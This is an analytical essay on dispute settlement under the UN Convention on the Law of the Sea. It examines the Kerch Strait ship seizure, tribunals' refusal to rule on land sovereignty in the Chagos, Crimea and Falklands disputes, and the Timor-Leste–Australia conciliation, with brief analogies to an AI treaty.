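Ukraine and Russia agree on most of the timeline, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Preliminary Objections of the Russian Federation* (2022) sets out almost hour by hour. Ukraine wanted to move the gunboats *Berdyansk* and *Nikopol* and the tug *Yani Kapu* from Odesa to a Ukrainian port on the Sea of Azov. The route passed Crimea, where Russia claimed the territorial sea and Ukraine rejected the claim.

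The evening before, a Russian coastguard cruiser had told the tug and a refuelling ship that the approach to the strait was closed. At least one of them had answered that it did not intend to enter. Before dawn the *Berdyansk* radioed that the gunboats and the tug would enter at six and go through the strait at about eight. The Russians replied that the area was closed and that ships had to give 48 hours' notice, though by Ukraine's account the rules required four hours.

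The three ships went in at six anyway. Russian vessels manoeuvred to block them, and one rammed the tug. The Ukrainians got past them to an anchorage and stayed there for about eight hours, surrounded by Russian ships, with military helicopters overhead. At some point the *Berdyansk* raised its guns, then lowered them.

In the early evening the Ukrainians gave up and turned for home. Two Russian coastguard ships followed, ordered them to stop, fired warning shots and then hit the *Berdyansk*, whose crew reported injuries. By half past ten the Russians had boarded all three ships and detained 24 servicemen. The same day Russia's security service, the FSB, which runs the coastguard, opened a criminal case for illegally crossing the border. It kept the ships as evidence.

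Ukraine sued in April 2019, claiming that Russia had violated the immunity that the Convention gives to warships and other government ships. Ukraine had to show that the dispute was not about military activities, even though its claim depended on its ships being naval vessels. Russia had to show that the dispute was military while it was prosecuting the sailors as border offenders.

### The order of May 2019

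Ukraine asked ITLOS for provisional measures while the arbitral tribunal was being formed, so ITLOS had to decide only whether the tribunal would appear to have jurisdiction. Russia did not attend the hearing but sent a memorandum arguing that the tribunal would not.

Under the order, the classification should rest mainly on "an objective evaluation of the nature of the activities in question", in light of the circumstances. The presence of naval ships was not enough to make a dispute military, because navies also do police work. A government's own label was not decisive either.

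Applying this, ITLOS gave weight to the subject of the dispute, which was whether the ships could pass through the strait. The Convention's rules on passage apply to merchant ships as well as warships. Russia had fired after the ships ignored orders to stop, which looked to ITLOS like force used to carry out an arrest. Russia had then charged the crews under its criminal law. ITLOS concluded that the dispute appeared to concern law enforcement unconnected with fisheries or research, so no exclusion applied.

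On 25 May 2019 ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ships and crews immediately. Russia freed the sailors on 7 September, in an exchange of 35 people from each side. It handed back the ships on 18 November, and they reached port "heavily damaged", according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine vs Russia*. The order may have added to the pressure on Russia, but a negotiated swap more than three months later is weak evidence that Russia was obeying it.

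### Did the order empty the exclusion?

Two days after the order, the American naval lawyer James Kraska published a blog post titled *Did ITLOS Just Kill the Military Activities Exemption in Article 298?* *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (Ishii, 2019) cites the post alongside Russia's memorandum. A naval lawyer has reason to worry, because in most clashes at sea short of war, at least one side says it is enforcing some rule. If that is enough to make the clash law enforcement, a state that has excluded military disputes can still be sued over nearly any such clash.

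Russia made a similar argument to the arbitrators, drawing on the separate opinion of Gao Zhiguo, the Chinese judge at ITLOS. It said the exclusion should apply when one state's military uses force against another state's warship. It also pointed out that four ITLOS judges had doubted that an action must be either military or law enforcement. The Russian judge, Roman Kolodkin, had dissented and called Ukraine's own conduct "purely military in nature".

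Ukraine replied that Article 298 lists military activities and law enforcement separately, so the drafters must have considered them different. The article also lets states exclude only two kinds of law enforcement. If "military" covered everything that armed government ships do, a state could exclude most of the other kinds too, and the limit would have little effect.

Ukraine's other argument concerned warship immunity, one of the oldest rules of the sea. Every dispute over the seizure of a warship involves a warship, so under a broad reading of the exclusion, a state that had opted out could never be sued for breaking that rule. Ukraine said that under its own reading the exclusion would still cover many cases, such as those in which the coastguard does not take the lead or forces shoot without following police procedure.

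Kraska's title overstates what an interim order can do. ITLOS said that its order did not prejudge the arbitrators' jurisdiction, and the arbitrators later disagreed with part of its reasoning. But the criticism identifies a real gap in the protection an opt-out gives. Ukraine filed its request on 16 April and had a binding order within six weeks. At that stage, ITLOS did not have to settle whether there was jurisdiction, only whether there appeared to be. A state with a valid exclusion may therefore have to release a ship long before anyone finally decides whether the exclusion applies.

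### The award of June 2022

Russia took part in the next stage, including a five-day hearing in October 2021. The arbitrators adopted the test from the 2019 order and made it a little more specific. They required a close connection between the subject of the dispute and the military activities. The activities also had to be of a kind that military vessels, or government vessels "carrying out military functions", would undertake.

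The tribunal classified the standoff as military from the morning until some point after the ships left the anchorage. The Ukrainian ships were redeploying from one port to another, and a checklist from the *Nikopol* told the crew to "sail covertly" past Russian observation. The ships were in constant contact with the defence ministry and had security service personnel on board. The tribunal took the raising and lowering of the guns, whatever it meant, as a sign that the crew thought they were in a confrontation. A ship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and Russian military helicopters had joined the Russian coastguard.

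The detention and prosecution were not military, because by then Russia had chosen to put the sailors through its ordinary criminal process.

The tribunal did not decide whether the chase, the shooting and the boarding were military activities. The military activities might have ended when the ships turned for home, with Russia policing its waters from then on, or only with the boarding and arrest. The arbitrators asked for more argument and postponed the question to the merits.

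Much of Ukraine's case depends on when the military phase ended. Ukraine had made no claim about the standoff, so it lost little when the tribunal declined to consider that part. It complains about the boarding, arrest, detention and prosecution. If the military phase ended at the anchorage, all of these claims can go ahead. If it lasted until the arrest, Russia can argue that the seizure itself is excluded and that the tribunal may judge only what came after. Ukraine could still win on the months of detention.

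Both governments had described the events at times as military and at times as non-military. The day after the seizure, Ukraine called it an act of aggression at the UN Security Council, and it later asked Russia to treat the sailors as prisoners of war. Russia answered in military terms at the Council but called the arrests law enforcement in its diplomatic notes. The South China Sea tribunal had held China to its claim that its island-building was civilian. The 2022 tribunal noted that precedent but did not hold either government to its statements, because neither had been consistent. It treated them only as evidence of how each side had understood the events.

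### Why the two bodies disagreed

Part of the difference comes from the stage of the case. ITLOS needed only a plausible basis for jurisdiction and heard oral argument from one side, while the arbitrators had full pleadings from both sides.

The two tribunals also asked different questions. ITLOS asked what the dispute as a whole was about and looked to its cause, which was a disagreement over passage. The arbitrators asked what the ships were doing at each point in the day, and they rejected Ukraine's "rigid 'either-or' proposition". In their view, an encounter can begin as law enforcement and become military, or the reverse.

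The arbitrators' approach fits the facts better. It is hard to describe eight hours of encirclement by warships and helicopters as routine law enforcement, or a criminal trial as a military operation. But a government can't easily predict which hour of an encounter a tribunal will later pick as the turning point, and five experienced arbitrators couldn't identify it after a week of hearings.

The tribunal also relied heavily on who owned the ships. It said that if merchant vessels had ignored the same orders, the matter "might well have been seen as law enforcement". This is in tension with the rule that the involvement of naval ships does not by itself make an activity military, although the tribunal did have other evidence about the mission.

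The exclusion may also give a state that wants to stay out of court an odd incentive to treat a captured crew as prisoners of war rather than criminal suspects. Russia lost the exclusion for the detention because it sent the sailors to a criminal court. If it had held them as prisoners of war, as Ukraine asked, it would have had a better argument that the military activities were still going on.

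### Eleven arbitrators and no final award

The tribunal has still not decided when the military activities ended. According to the case history published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), Russia challenged two of the five arbitrators in November 2023: Rüdiger Wolfrum and the tribunal's president, Donald McRae. Both had voted for a declaration on Russian aggression in Ukraine by the Institute of International Law, a scholarly body, and had not disclosed their votes. In March 2024 the other three arbitrators upheld the challenge two to one, with the British member, Sir Christopher Greenwood, dissenting. McRae and Wolfrum resigned the same day.

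The two governments could not agree on how to replace them, so Ukraine asked the president of ITLOS to make the appointments. Russia rejected his choices in August 2024 and suspended its participation. One of the new arbitrators withdrew within days. Russia also objected to another, James Kateka, and to the make-up of the tribunal as a whole, but the tribunal rejected both objections in 2025. That August, Russia formally withdrew from the case and said it would treat all future decisions as void, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia withdraws from Arbitration Tribunal (The Hague) case on seizure of ships* (2025).

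The tribunal scheduled a hearing for January 2026, but Russia's appointee withdrew in December because of his health. The tribunal rescheduled the hearing for 9 and 10 July. His replacement, Nguyen Hong Thao, also withdrew, and Russia did not name anyone else. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea filled the seat on 24 July, according to that tribunal's *New Arbitrator Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings Instituted by Ukraine* (2026). The July hearing did not take place, presumably because of the vacancy.

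The hearing opened on 30 November 2026, behind closed doors and without Russia. Ukraine's representative, Anton Korynevych, hoped for an award in 2027, according to BlackSeaNews' *Захоплення Росією українських кораблів у 2018 році*. He said Ukraine was also challenging the sailors' detention at the European Court of Human Rights, where Article 298 does not apply.

Eleven people have now sat on this five-member tribunal. Only two of the current members signed the 2022 award: Greenwood and the tribunal's president, Gudmundur Eiriksson of Iceland. The other three are new and will help decide a question that their predecessors framed but could not answer.

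They must also rule on other objections that the 2022 award postponed. Russia argues that Article 32 does not itself give warships immunity in another state's territorial sea and only preserves whatever immunity they have under other law. It quoted an opinion that Wolfrum co-wrote in the *Libertad* case. If Russia is right, it matters where the arrests took place. Both sides agree that Russia boarded the *Nikopol* outside the territorial sea, but disagree about the other two ships.

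### *Arctic Sunrise* and the exclusion for law enforcement

Russia had excluded law-enforcement disputes in broad terms, but in November 2014 the *Arctic Sunrise* tribunal refused to apply that exclusion beyond fisheries and research. Russia therefore could not rely on it if the arrest was law enforcement.

In that case, armed Russian officers boarded the Greenpeace ship by helicopter in September 2013. They detained all 30 people on board and took the ship to Murmansk. ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone detained once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million. Russia dropped the prosecutions under an amnesty that December and released the ship the following year.

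In August 2015 the arbitrators held that Russia had broken the Convention by boarding and seizing the ship without Dutch consent. In July 2017 they ordered it to pay about €5.4 million plus interest. Russia did not pay that sum, but in May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which it paid €2.7 million. A narrow reading of the exclusion thus led to a payment of about half the award.

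The seizure of the *Arctic Sunrise* had some of the features that Russia later called military. Armed officers of the same security service used a helicopter and took control of a foreign ship by force. But the ship was civilian, and nobody treated the arrest as a clash between two armed forces.

### One day, several answers

In the Kerch Strait case, whether the action counts as military depends heavily on the test used. Each row below applies a different test to the same ships and crews.

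| Test | Standoff | Chase and boarding | Detention and trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: does it relate to the armed forces? | Military | Military | Military |
| Ukraine: what conduct does the claim challenge? | Not part of the claim | Law enforcement | Law enforcement |
| ITLOS: what is the dispute as a whole about? | Not classified separately | Law enforcement, on a first look | Law enforcement, on a first look |
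| Arbitrators: what was happening at the time? | Military | Undecided | Not military |

Each of these tests is plausible, though each has drawbacks. Russia's is the easiest to apply, but it would count a navy's rescue of flood victims as military. Ukraine's gives the claimant a lot of influence over the result, since a careful lawyer can leave the military part of an incident out of the claim. The result of the ITLOS test depends on how far back a judge looks for what caused the dispute, because the disagreement over passage through the strait was also part of the dispute over Crimea. The arbitrators' test can split a single encounter, so that a court can hear claims about some parts of it but not others.

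A treaty could remove some of the doubt by saying whether "military" refers to who acts, to the purpose or to the kind of force used, and whether an activity can be military and civilian at once. Some doubt would remain however the treaty was drafted, because states use the same equipment and people for both purposes. In the other Ukrainian case against Russia, the tribunal observed in 2020 that forces one government regards as civilian may count as military elsewhere.

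The same problem would arise under an AI treaty if a defence ministry and commercial customers shared a computing centre. A test based on ownership would be simple, but a government could get around it by moving civilian work into a military building. A test based on what the machines were doing would be fairer but much harder to apply. Off Crimea, both sides had ships present and could hear the radio traffic, so they agreed on most of the facts. But in a computing centre, the operator might hold the only record of which job ran when.

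## Can a tribunal rule when the dispute turns on who owns the land?

A state has rights at sea because it owns a coast. A government that claims its neighbour's island can therefore object to every fishing licence and oil well in the waters around it. The Convention has no rules on who owns land, but neither Article 297 nor Article 298 excludes disputes about ownership from binding settlement. Tribunals have still refused to decide these disputes, citing Article 288, which limits their jurisdiction to disputes "concerning the interpretation or application of this Convention".

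This implied limit protects every party, whether or not it has made a declaration. Arbitrators set it out in 2015 in a case about the Chagos Archipelago. ITLOS applied it on 28 November 2026, when it refused to halt an oil project off the Falkland Islands.

### Chagos and the weight of a dispute

In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent three years later. The largest island, Diego Garcia, now has an American military base. To get Mauritian politicians to agree, Britain promised to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. It also promised to keep fishing rights available as far as practicable, and to preserve the benefit of any oil or minerals for Mauritius. In 2010 Britain declared a marine reserve around the islands that would end commercial fishing there, and Mauritius started an Annex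 VII arbitration.

Mauritius argued first that Britain could not create the reserve because it was not the "coastal State". The Convention uses that term throughout, so Mauritius said that deciding who qualified meant applying the Convention. The arbitrators voted three to two not to hear this claim. They asked where the "relative weight of the dispute" lay. The tribunal could hear the claim if the two governments mainly disagreed about what "coastal State" meant, even if sovereignty came into it, but not if they mainly disagreed about who owned the islands. The majority concluded that the dispute was about ownership, because the governments had argued over the islands for decades and a ruling would probably have had effects far beyond the reserve.

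Part XV mentions land only in Article 298, and both sides drew support from it. When a state has opted out of binding rulings on a sea boundary, the article does not require conciliation if the commission would also have to consider an unsettled claim to land. Mauritius argued that this exception would be unnecessary if land disputes were already outside the system. The majority answered that governments which would not even let conciliators give non-binding advice about their territory had surely not agreed to let judges rule on it. It added that if the drafters had expected such cases, they would have let states opt out of them, as they did for sea boundaries.

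The dissenters, James Kateka and Rüdiger Wolfrum, saw no basis in the Convention's text for excluding sovereignty disputes in general. They would have heard the claim, and they considered that Britain had violated Mauritius's right to self-determination by separating the islands.

The majority better explains what governments intended in 1982. Kenya and Brazil had fought to keep judges away from their fishing rules, and it is hard to believe that they silently gave the same judges power over their islands. But the dissenters were right that courts often have to decide a preliminary question that their own treaty does not govern. The majority partly accepted this and did not rule out that a "minor issue" of sovereignty could be incidental to a genuine law of the sea dispute. If two states litigated over pollution along 500 kilometres of coast and disagreed about who owns one rock at the end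 of it, a tribunal that weighs the dispute as a whole could probably hear the case.

Mauritius won unanimously on another claim, that Britain had ignored the promises of 1965 when it created the reserve. The tribunal could decide this claim even if it assumed that Britain was the coastal state, because a coastal state must respect the rights that others hold in its waters. The tribunal found that the promises were legally binding and that Britain had broken the Convention by failing to take proper account of them.

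### Mauritius and the Maldives

Mauritius then got a ruling on the islands without British consent. The UN General Assembly may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question, and in 2017 it asked about Chagos. The ICJ advised in February 2019 that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. That May the Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand that Britain withdraw within six months, but Britain did not do so.

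Mauritius also wanted to settle its sea boundary with the Maldives, which lie north of Chagos. The two governments agreed to use a special chamber of ITLOS, but the Maldives objected that the chamber could not draw a boundary until somebody had decided whether Chagos belonged to Mauritius or to Britain.

In January 2021 the chamber rejected the objection. It held that the ICJ had in substance already settled this land dispute, and it did not claim a power to settle such disputes itself. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the chamber gave the legal findings in the ICJ's opinion as much authority as those in a judgment, and it inferred from them that Mauritius was sovereign. It regarded Britain's continuing claim as a mere assertion, which was not enough to show that a dispute still existed.

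Bernard Oxman, the judge chosen by the Maldives, disagreed. The chamber's inference is open to question because the ICJ had treated the matter as one of decolonisation and had not set out to decide a territorial dispute between two states. Britain had also never consented to a ruling on ownership and was not a party to the boundary case. The effect on Britain was limited, however, because the April 2023 judgment that drew the boundary binds only Mauritius and the Maldives.

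### Crimea and the award of 2020

Ukraine had less success with a similar argument. It sued Russia in September 2016 over the waters around Crimea, which Russia had annexed in March 2014. Some of its claims were about the fish, oil and gas that Russia was taking there, which belonged to Ukraine only if Ukraine was the coastal state.

Ukraine maintained that there was no genuine dispute for Russia to rely on. Russia had recognised Crimea as Ukrainian in earlier treaties, and the General Assembly had called on states not to recognise any change in its status. Ukraine also argued that Russia would benefit from its own illegal act if it could stop the case by asserting a claim that most governments rejected.

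In February 2020 the tribunal upheld Russia's objection. It found that a real dispute over Crimea existed and declined to ask whether Russia's claim was plausible. The Assembly's resolutions did not settle the matter, because many states had abstained or voted against them and they were worded as recommendations. The tribunal therefore refused to hear any claim that would require it to rule, "directly or implicitly", on who was sovereign over Crimea.

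Jin-Hyun Paik, a South Korean judge, presided over the tribunal and, eleven months later, over the chamber in the Maldives case. The two decisions are compatible, but the difference between them is narrow. Many states had also abstained on the Chagos resolution, but Mauritius had an opinion from the ICJ, which Ukraine lacked.

Ukraine's case continued after the 2020 award, in which the tribunal rejected several other Russian objections and postponed deciding the status of the Sea of Azov. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Ukraine filed a revised statement of its case in May 2021. Ukraine focused on claims it hoped to win without a ruling on Crimea.

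### The Sea of Azov and the award of 2026

The Sea of Azov lies between Ukraine and Russia, and ships can reach it from the Black Sea only through the Kerch Strait. After annexing Crimea, Russia built a bridge to it across the strait. Ukraine complained about the bridge's effects on shipping and the environment, about Russian inspections of ships bound for its ports, and about Russia's treatment of wrecks and other underwater remains.

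The tribunal heard the case in autumn 2024, decided it on 22 April 2026 and published the award on 15 June. All five arbitrators, including those Ukraine and Russia had appointed, agreed on every point. The tribunal rejected three general objections by Russia, according to the official summary in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dispute Concerning Coastal State Rights in the Black Sea, Sea of Azov* (2026).

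Russia first relied on Article 298, under which both countries had excluded disputes involving historic bays or titles. It said that the Sea of Azov and the strait had long been subject to historic title. In the South China Sea case, the tribunal had found that China was not claiming historic title. Russia expressly claimed it, so the arbitrators had to decide whether the title existed.

The tribunal held that it had the power to check the claim of historic title. The Russian Empire and the Soviet Union had treated the Sea of Azov as their own, but the evidence did not clearly show that they had done so because of historic title. A state can also close off a bay with a narrow mouth under the ordinary rules on coastlines, which do not require historic title. Soviet legislation after 1960 had treated the Sea of Azov as internal waters that those rules could justify. The exclusion therefore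 did not apply. A government that wants to use it has to prove its title, and a long record of control is not enough if the control might have had another legal basis.

Russia's second argument was that the Sea of Azov and the strait were internal waters, which the Convention hardly regulates. The arbitrators agreed that these were internal waters and found that this status had survived the breakup of the Soviet Union, although two states now shared the coast. They drew support from a 2003 treaty between Ukraine and Russia on cooperation in these waters. But they did not accept that every dispute about internal waters falls outside the Convention. Its rules on pollution, for example, apply there too, so the tribunal examined each claim separately.

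Finally, Russia argued that its claim on 30 September 2022 to three more Ukrainian regions, Donetsk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, had created a sovereignty dispute over the coast of the Sea of Azov as well. The tribunal rejected this because it determines its jurisdiction as of the day the case began, and nothing either side does later can remove it. When the case began in September 2016, nobody disputed that Ukraine had a coast on that sea.

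Ukraine defeated all three objections but lost its navigation claims because of the finding about internal waters. It had argued that ships had a right of transit passage through the Kerch Strait. That right exists only in straits that connect one area of high seas or EEZ with another. Internal waters are neither, so the strait did not qualify. Ukraine's complaint about inspections in the Sea of Azov also failed, because it relied on freedoms that apply only further out to sea.

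The 2003 treaty might have helped Ukraine. It gave Ukrainian and Russian ships free passage, and in the tribunal's view it required the two governments to agree on measures such as compulsory pilots and one-way traffic. The arbitrators wrote that imposing such measures unilaterally would have been contrary to the treaty. But they did not take the point further, because Ukraine had not alleged a breach of the treaty and maintained that it did not apply. Relying on it would probably have weakened Ukraine's argument that these were not internal waters. Ukraine also faced the rule that a tribunal under the Convention cannot find a breach of another treaty, which had been a problem for Ireland in the MOX Plant case.

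Most of Ukraine's other claims failed too:

- Russia had closed the Black Sea approach to the strait for about six months in 2021, which the tribunal found lawful.
- The tribunal had no power to decide who owned two Ukrainian drilling rigs that Russia had seized off Crimea. It could hear the complaint that Russia had registered them under its own flag, but it found no breach.
- Ukraine did not prove its allegations about a Byzantine shipwreck, a terracotta fragment and two sunken aircraft.
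- Russia's conduct during the case was not serious enough to count as aggravating the dispute.

The tribunal upheld some of Ukraine's environmental claims. Article 206 requires a state to assess planned activities under its "jurisdiction or control" if they may seriously harm the sea, and to communicate the results. The tribunal found that Russia had not spent long enough on its assessments for the bridge, the power cables and the gas pipelines, and could not show that it had collected enough data before work started. Russia did not claim to have communicated the reports as the Convention requires. The tribunal also found that Russia had failed in its duty to cooperate, although it noted that both countries had fallen short. It found no breach in how Russia monitored the projects afterwards or responded to a small oil spill near Sevastopol.

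The tribunal's only remedy was a declaration that Russia had broken the Convention. It ordered no reparation, did not order Russia to stop anything, and left each side to pay its own costs. Both governments claimed victory. Ukraine had a unanimous finding of breach, and Russia still had its bridge. After almost ten years, Ukraine had no ruling on the resources off Crimea and no remedy for its shipping.

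### Argentina and the Falkland Islands

Argentina brought a case in 2026 that depended much more directly on ownership. Britain has governed the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, since 1833, and bases its claim on that and on the islanders' right to self-determination. Argentina says it inherited the islands from Spain. Shrivastava and Yiallourides recount the history in EJIL: Talk!'s *Can Argentina Bring UNCLOS Proceedings Against the UK* (2026). The two countries fought a war over the islands in 1982. In 1995 they agreed to cooperate on oil in part of the surrounding waters, but Argentina ended that arrangement in 2007.

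The new dispute is about Sea Lion, an oil field about 220 kilometres north of the islands, where two companies, Rockhopper and Navitas, plan to start extracting oil in 2028. On 28 September 2026, Argentina started an Annex VII arbitration over what its notice called "unilateral exploration and exploitation by the British Government" of natural resources around the islands (quoted in ITLOS, *Case Concerning Hydrocarbon Exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean*, 2026). On 13 October, Argentina asked ITLOS to stop new drilling and licences until the arbitrators could take over.

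Global Issues' *Tribunal rejects Argentina’s bid to halt oil drilling off Falkland Islands (Malvinas)* (2026) reports that Argentina insisted it was not asking the judges to settle who owned the islands. Britain replied that the case was entirely about ownership. ITLOS agreed with Britain by 18 votes to 3 and found that the arbitrators would not have jurisdiction even *prima facie*.

Argentina's main claim, one of four the order dealt with, was that Britain had violated the rights of the coastal state. ITLOS held that ruling on this claim "requires the identification of the coastal State" (quoted in MercoPress, *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion*, 2026). To identify that state, a tribunal would have to apply rules on acquiring territory, which the Convention does not contain.

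Argentina also claimed that neither side should exploit disputed resources unilaterally. Articles 74 and 83 require restraint from neighbours who have not yet agreed on a boundary. In such a situation in 2015, between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, a special chamber of ITLOS forbade new drilling while it decided where the boundary lay. *ITLOS says no on Sea Lion* (Blaha, 2026) explains that this precedent did not help Argentina because Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire agreed on who owned each coast and needed a line between their overlapping zones, whereas Argentina and Britain claim the same coast. A boundary claim might have failed anyway, since Argentina has excluded boundary disputes under Article 298 and so cannot bring one without British consent.

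The environmental claim failed because deciding which country had to protect those waters "would necessarily entail a decision on sovereignty". The last claim was that Britain had aggravated the dispute and failed to act in good faith. ITLOS held that the general duties in Articles 279 and 300 cannot establish jurisdiction by themselves. The arbitrators in Ukraine's case had similarly written in April that a tribunal can judge whether a state has aggravated a dispute only if it has jurisdiction over that dispute.

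ITLOS lacked jurisdiction, so it did not consider whether drilling would cause irreparable harm. The Chilean and Brazilian judges voted with the majority, according to Perfil's *Brasil y Chile votaron contra la Argentina en el reclamo* (2026), so the vote did not follow regional lines.

Argentina did get some assurances from the hearing. ITLOS recorded Britain's statements that drilling would not begin before 21 March 2027 or extraction before March 2028, and that Britain would grant no further licences because the licensing regime is suspended. Blaha thinks this looks much like the pause on new activity he had expected ITLOS to order. But the dates match the companies' own schedule, so Britain may have given up very little apart from the statement on licences.

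### What the arbitrators can still decide

The order does not bind the arbitral tribunal, whose members the parties or the president of ITLOS should finish appointing by about January 2027. The tribunal will decide for itself whether it has jurisdiction, after fuller argument, and could order its own provisional measures. Argentina has vowed to continue, according to Al-Monitor's *UN-backed court rejects Argentine bid to halt Falklands oil project* (2026).

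The claimant's chances on the present claims look poor. ITLOS usually finds *prima facie* jurisdiction, and it did so in the Southern Bluefin Tuna case, which the arbitrators later declined to hear. A claimant that fails this test will struggle to meet the stricter one that arbitrators apply when they decide whether they have jurisdiction.

Argentina could instead bring a claim that does not depend on who owns the islands. The Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion* recommends this approach, which the Philippines used in the South China Sea, and adds that separate opinions by some ITLOS judges may show how to construct such a case. The duty to assess environmental harm applies to whichever state has an activity under its jurisdiction or control, and in Ukraine's case the arbitrators applied it to a bridge to Crimea without deciding who owned Crimea. Argentina could make a similar claim. Britain controls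 licensing around the Falklands whoever owns them, so Argentina could ask whether Britain had assessed the project properly and communicated the results.

Even if Argentina won, it would get a ruling on how Britain supervises the oil project, not on who is entitled to the oil. The argument would also be awkward at home. It works best if Argentina assumes for the purposes of the case that the islands are British, but the Argentine constitution makes recovering them a permanent national objective.

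### The test and its critics

Tribunals have worded the test differently. The *Chagos* majority weighed the dispute as a whole, and left open the possibility that a tribunal could decide a minor question about land. The South China Sea tribunal also considered the claimant's real aim. In the 2020 award and the 2026 order, the test is mainly whether a ruling would require a decision on sovereignty. The results in these cases mostly fit a simpler test, which is whether the answer to the claim would change if the land belonged to the other side.

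| Claim | Does the answer depend on who owns the land? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain is not the coastal state at Chagos | Yes | Not heard |
| Britain ignored its promises to Mauritius when it created the reserve | No | Heard and upheld |
| Where the boundary between Mauritius and the Maldives lies | Yes, but the chamber considered ownership settled | Heard |
| Russia took fish, oil and gas off Crimea | Yes | Not heard |
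| Russia did not properly assess the effects of the Kerch bridge | No | Heard and upheld |
| Britain allowed oil projects that violate Argentina's rights off the Falklands | Yes | No jurisdiction *prima facie* |

Ukraine objected that if a sovereignty dispute defeats a claim, a defendant has a reason to start one. A state could seize a stretch of coast, declare it its own, and then argue before any tribunal that the case is really about land. It would not need an opt-out declaration under Article 298.

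Tribunals have limited this danger in three ways. The land dispute must already exist when the case begins, so Russia's 2022 claims came too late to affect a case from 2016. The defendant avoids a ruling only on the claims that depend on who owns the land. After the Maldives case, a claim to land may no longer count if the ICJ has in effect rejected it.

Limiting jurisdiction can also be defended on principle, because without a limit a claimant could take almost any territorial dispute to court by citing an article that mentions the coastal state. Britain and Argentina both accepted compulsory settlement of disputes about the law of the sea when they joined the Convention, but neither agreed to let five arbitrators decide who owns the Falklands. Governments with disputed islands might well leave, or refuse to join, a treaty that exposed them to such rulings.

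The reply justifies having a limit, but it does not fully answer Ukraine's argument. Russia annexed Crimea two and a half years before Ukraine sued, so its claim to Crimea counted, while its later annexations did not. A government that has not been sued before it seizes territory can therefore keep the offshore resources without facing a ruling on them. The limit presumably applies to the occupier's claims too, so Russia could not ask a tribunal to uphold its fishing rights off Crimea, though an occupier that already controls the water has much less need of a tribunal.

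Tribunals could reduce the problem by disregarding plainly hopeless claims. The 2020 tribunal rejected such a plausibility test because judging the strength of a claim to land comes close to judging the claim itself. For some duties, treaty drafters have an easier solution, which is to base the duty on control instead of ownership, as Article 206 does. An AI treaty could likewise require whichever government controls a computing centre to report on it, so that a tribunal could enforce the duty even if two states claimed the land underneath.

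## What still binds a state that has opted out?

When a state has excluded a dispute under Article 298, its opponent usually has no compulsory procedure left. If the dispute is about boundaries or historic title, however, the opponent can still bring the state before a conciliation commission. An opt-out also has little or no effect on the separate procedures for detained ships and for mining on the international seabed.

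### How compulsory conciliation works

A state that has excluded disputes over sea boundaries or historic title cannot refuse conciliation, though it need not accept the conciliation commission's terms. The other side can start conciliation if the dispute arose after the Convention entered into force and negotiations have not produced an agreement within a reasonable time.

A state cannot demand conciliation if the dispute involves an unsettled claim to land, an exception that came up in the Chagos case, or if an existing agreement already settles the boundary or sets out how to settle it. The land exception keeps some of the most dangerous disputes out of conciliation. For example, the Philippines could hardly have used conciliation to get a boundary around the Spratlys, because several governments claim the islands.

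Under Annex V of the Convention, the state that starts conciliation appoints two conciliators, and the other state has 21 days to appoint two more. The four then choose a chair. If the other state does not cooperate, the UN Secretary-General can fill the empty seats, and the commission can proceed without that state. The commission also decides any objection to its own competence.

The commission has 12 months to report. If the two states have settled by then, the report records their agreement. Otherwise the commission gives its conclusions on the facts and the law and recommends terms for a settlement.

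Article 298 then requires the two states to negotiate on the basis of the report. If they fail to agree, they "shall, by mutual consent," take the question to a court or tribunal. Either state can refuse this step by withholding its consent, despite the word "shall". A government can therefore attend the conciliation, negotiate without result and still keep the boundary dispute out of court.

### Timor-Leste and Australia

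States have used this procedure only once. Timor-Leste, which lies north of Australia, became independent in May 2002. Two months earlier, Australia had excluded boundary disputes under Article 298 and also from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. From independence, therefore, Timor-Leste could not take Australia to court over their boundary.

Australia and Timor-Leste are less than 400 nautical miles apart, so their 200-mile zones overlap. Timor-Leste wanted a line halfway between them. Australia had long argued that its continental shelf extended to a deep trough much closer to Timor. The disputed area contained oil and gas, and the two governments shared the revenue under a series of temporary treaties. One of these, from 2006, equally divided the revenue from Greater Sunrise, a large undeveloped gas field, and barred both sides from pursuing their boundary claims for 50 years.

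Timor-Leste later accused Australia of bugging its government offices during earlier negotiations. In 2013 it joined the Convention and started an arbitration to have the 2006 treaty declared invalid. In April 2016 it demanded conciliation.

Australia took part but argued that the commission had no competence. It relied on the ban in the 2006 treaty and on letters from 2003 in which, it said, the two governments had agreed to settle the boundary by negotiation. It also argued that the dispute was too old. The governments had disagreed about the boundary since 2002, but the Convention had been in force between them only since 2013.

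The commission rejected these objections in September 2016. It found that the letters were not a binding agreement. The 2006 treaty was binding, but it postponed the boundary question without providing a way to settle it, so it did not displace the Convention's procedures. The commission also held that the Convention's "entry into force" meant its general entry into force in 1994. Australia accepted the decision and stayed in the process.

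Before turning to the boundary, the conciliators worked out a set of confidence-building steps with the two governments, which all three announced in January 2017. Timor-Leste gave notice that it was ending the 2006 treaty, and Australia accepted its right to do so. Timor-Leste also withdrew two arbitrations, one over the alleged spying and one about a gas pipeline. Both governments committed to negotiating a permanent boundary. They kept an older revenue-sharing treaty in force for the time being, so that companies already producing oil and gas under it would not lose their legal basis.

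Timor-Leste gave up its lawsuits, and Australia gave up a treaty that would have protected it from boundary claims for decades. Each could check within weeks that the other had done so.

The commission then met the two delegations in private, often separately, and offered informal suggestions. It also talked to the companies that held rights in Greater Sunrise. The governments agreed on the main terms in Copenhagen on 30 August 2017 and signed a treaty in New York on 6 March 2018. The boundary runs roughly midway between the coasts for much of its length. Under the treaty, Timor-Leste gets 70 per cent of the government revenue from Greater Sunrise if a pipeline takes the gas to Timor-Leste, or 80 per cent if it goes to Australia, up from 50 per cent before. The governments and the companies could not agree on where the pipeline would go.

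### Why a non-binding process worked

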